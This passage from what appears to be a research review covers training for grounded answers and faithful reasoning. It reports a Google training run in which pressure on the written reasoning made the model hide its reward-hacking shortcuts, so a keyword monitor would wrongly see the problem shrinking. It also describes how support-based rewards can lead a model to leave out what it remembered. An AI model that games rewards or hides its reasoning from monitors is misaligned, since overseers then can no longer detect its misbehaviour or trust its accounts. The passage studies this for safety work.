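| Zhou and colleagues | Rewarded | Rewarded for thoughts that follow a search | Only a match between the last thought and the answer |
| Noonan and colleagues | Rewarded | Not rewarded | Rewarded indirectly, through answers that use the store |

A false sentence that agrees with a mistaken source gets the same reward as a true one. SCOTT and FRODO reward the use of stated knowledge more directly than any of these methods, since they require the answer to change when the text changes. However, they do this by teaching a model to follow text that is wrong.

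### When training changes what a model writes

Rewarding or penalising a model's text can change the text without changing the behaviour it describes. Google found a clear case of this in a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning. The model sometimes reward-hacked by taking shortcuts, and Google tracked how often its reasoning mentioned them.

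Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% at the end.

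Suppose the number of shortcuts grew by 26%, as the signs of them did. For every 100 shortcuts at the start, there would be 126 at the end. Unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46, while mentioned ones would have fallen only from 89 to 80. Most of the 61% drop in telltale words would then have come from reasoning that still mentioned shortcuts but used fewer of those words. Anyone who searched the reasoning for such words would have thought the problem was shrinking.

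The pressure on the reasoning seems to have caused the change, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run with the reasoning hidden. But this is one small run, and the size of the effect could differ elsewhere.

Google writes, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*, that it avoids training directly against the systems that monitor its models' reasoning, because it wants that reasoning to remain useful for finding misbehaviour. The reasoning may become less informative even without such training. thezvi suggests that indirect pressure may also contribute.

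Rewarding supported sentences differs from discouraging mentions of shortcuts, because a model can earn the reward of Nie and colleagues by reading the passage more carefully. Their gains in accuracy suggest that this is some of what happened. But if a model answers from something it remembers that isn't in the passage, it loses reward by writing the memory down and gains reward by quoting a related sentence from the passage instead. Its text then becomes a worse account of how it reached the answer. Scores for support would rise whether the model read more carefully or left out what it remembered, so only an intervention that the training had not already rewarded could tell the two apart.

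Hiding the question from the answering step gives some protection here, because a memory that the writing model leaves out of the text can't reach that step. That memory can still affect which sentence the writing model passes on.
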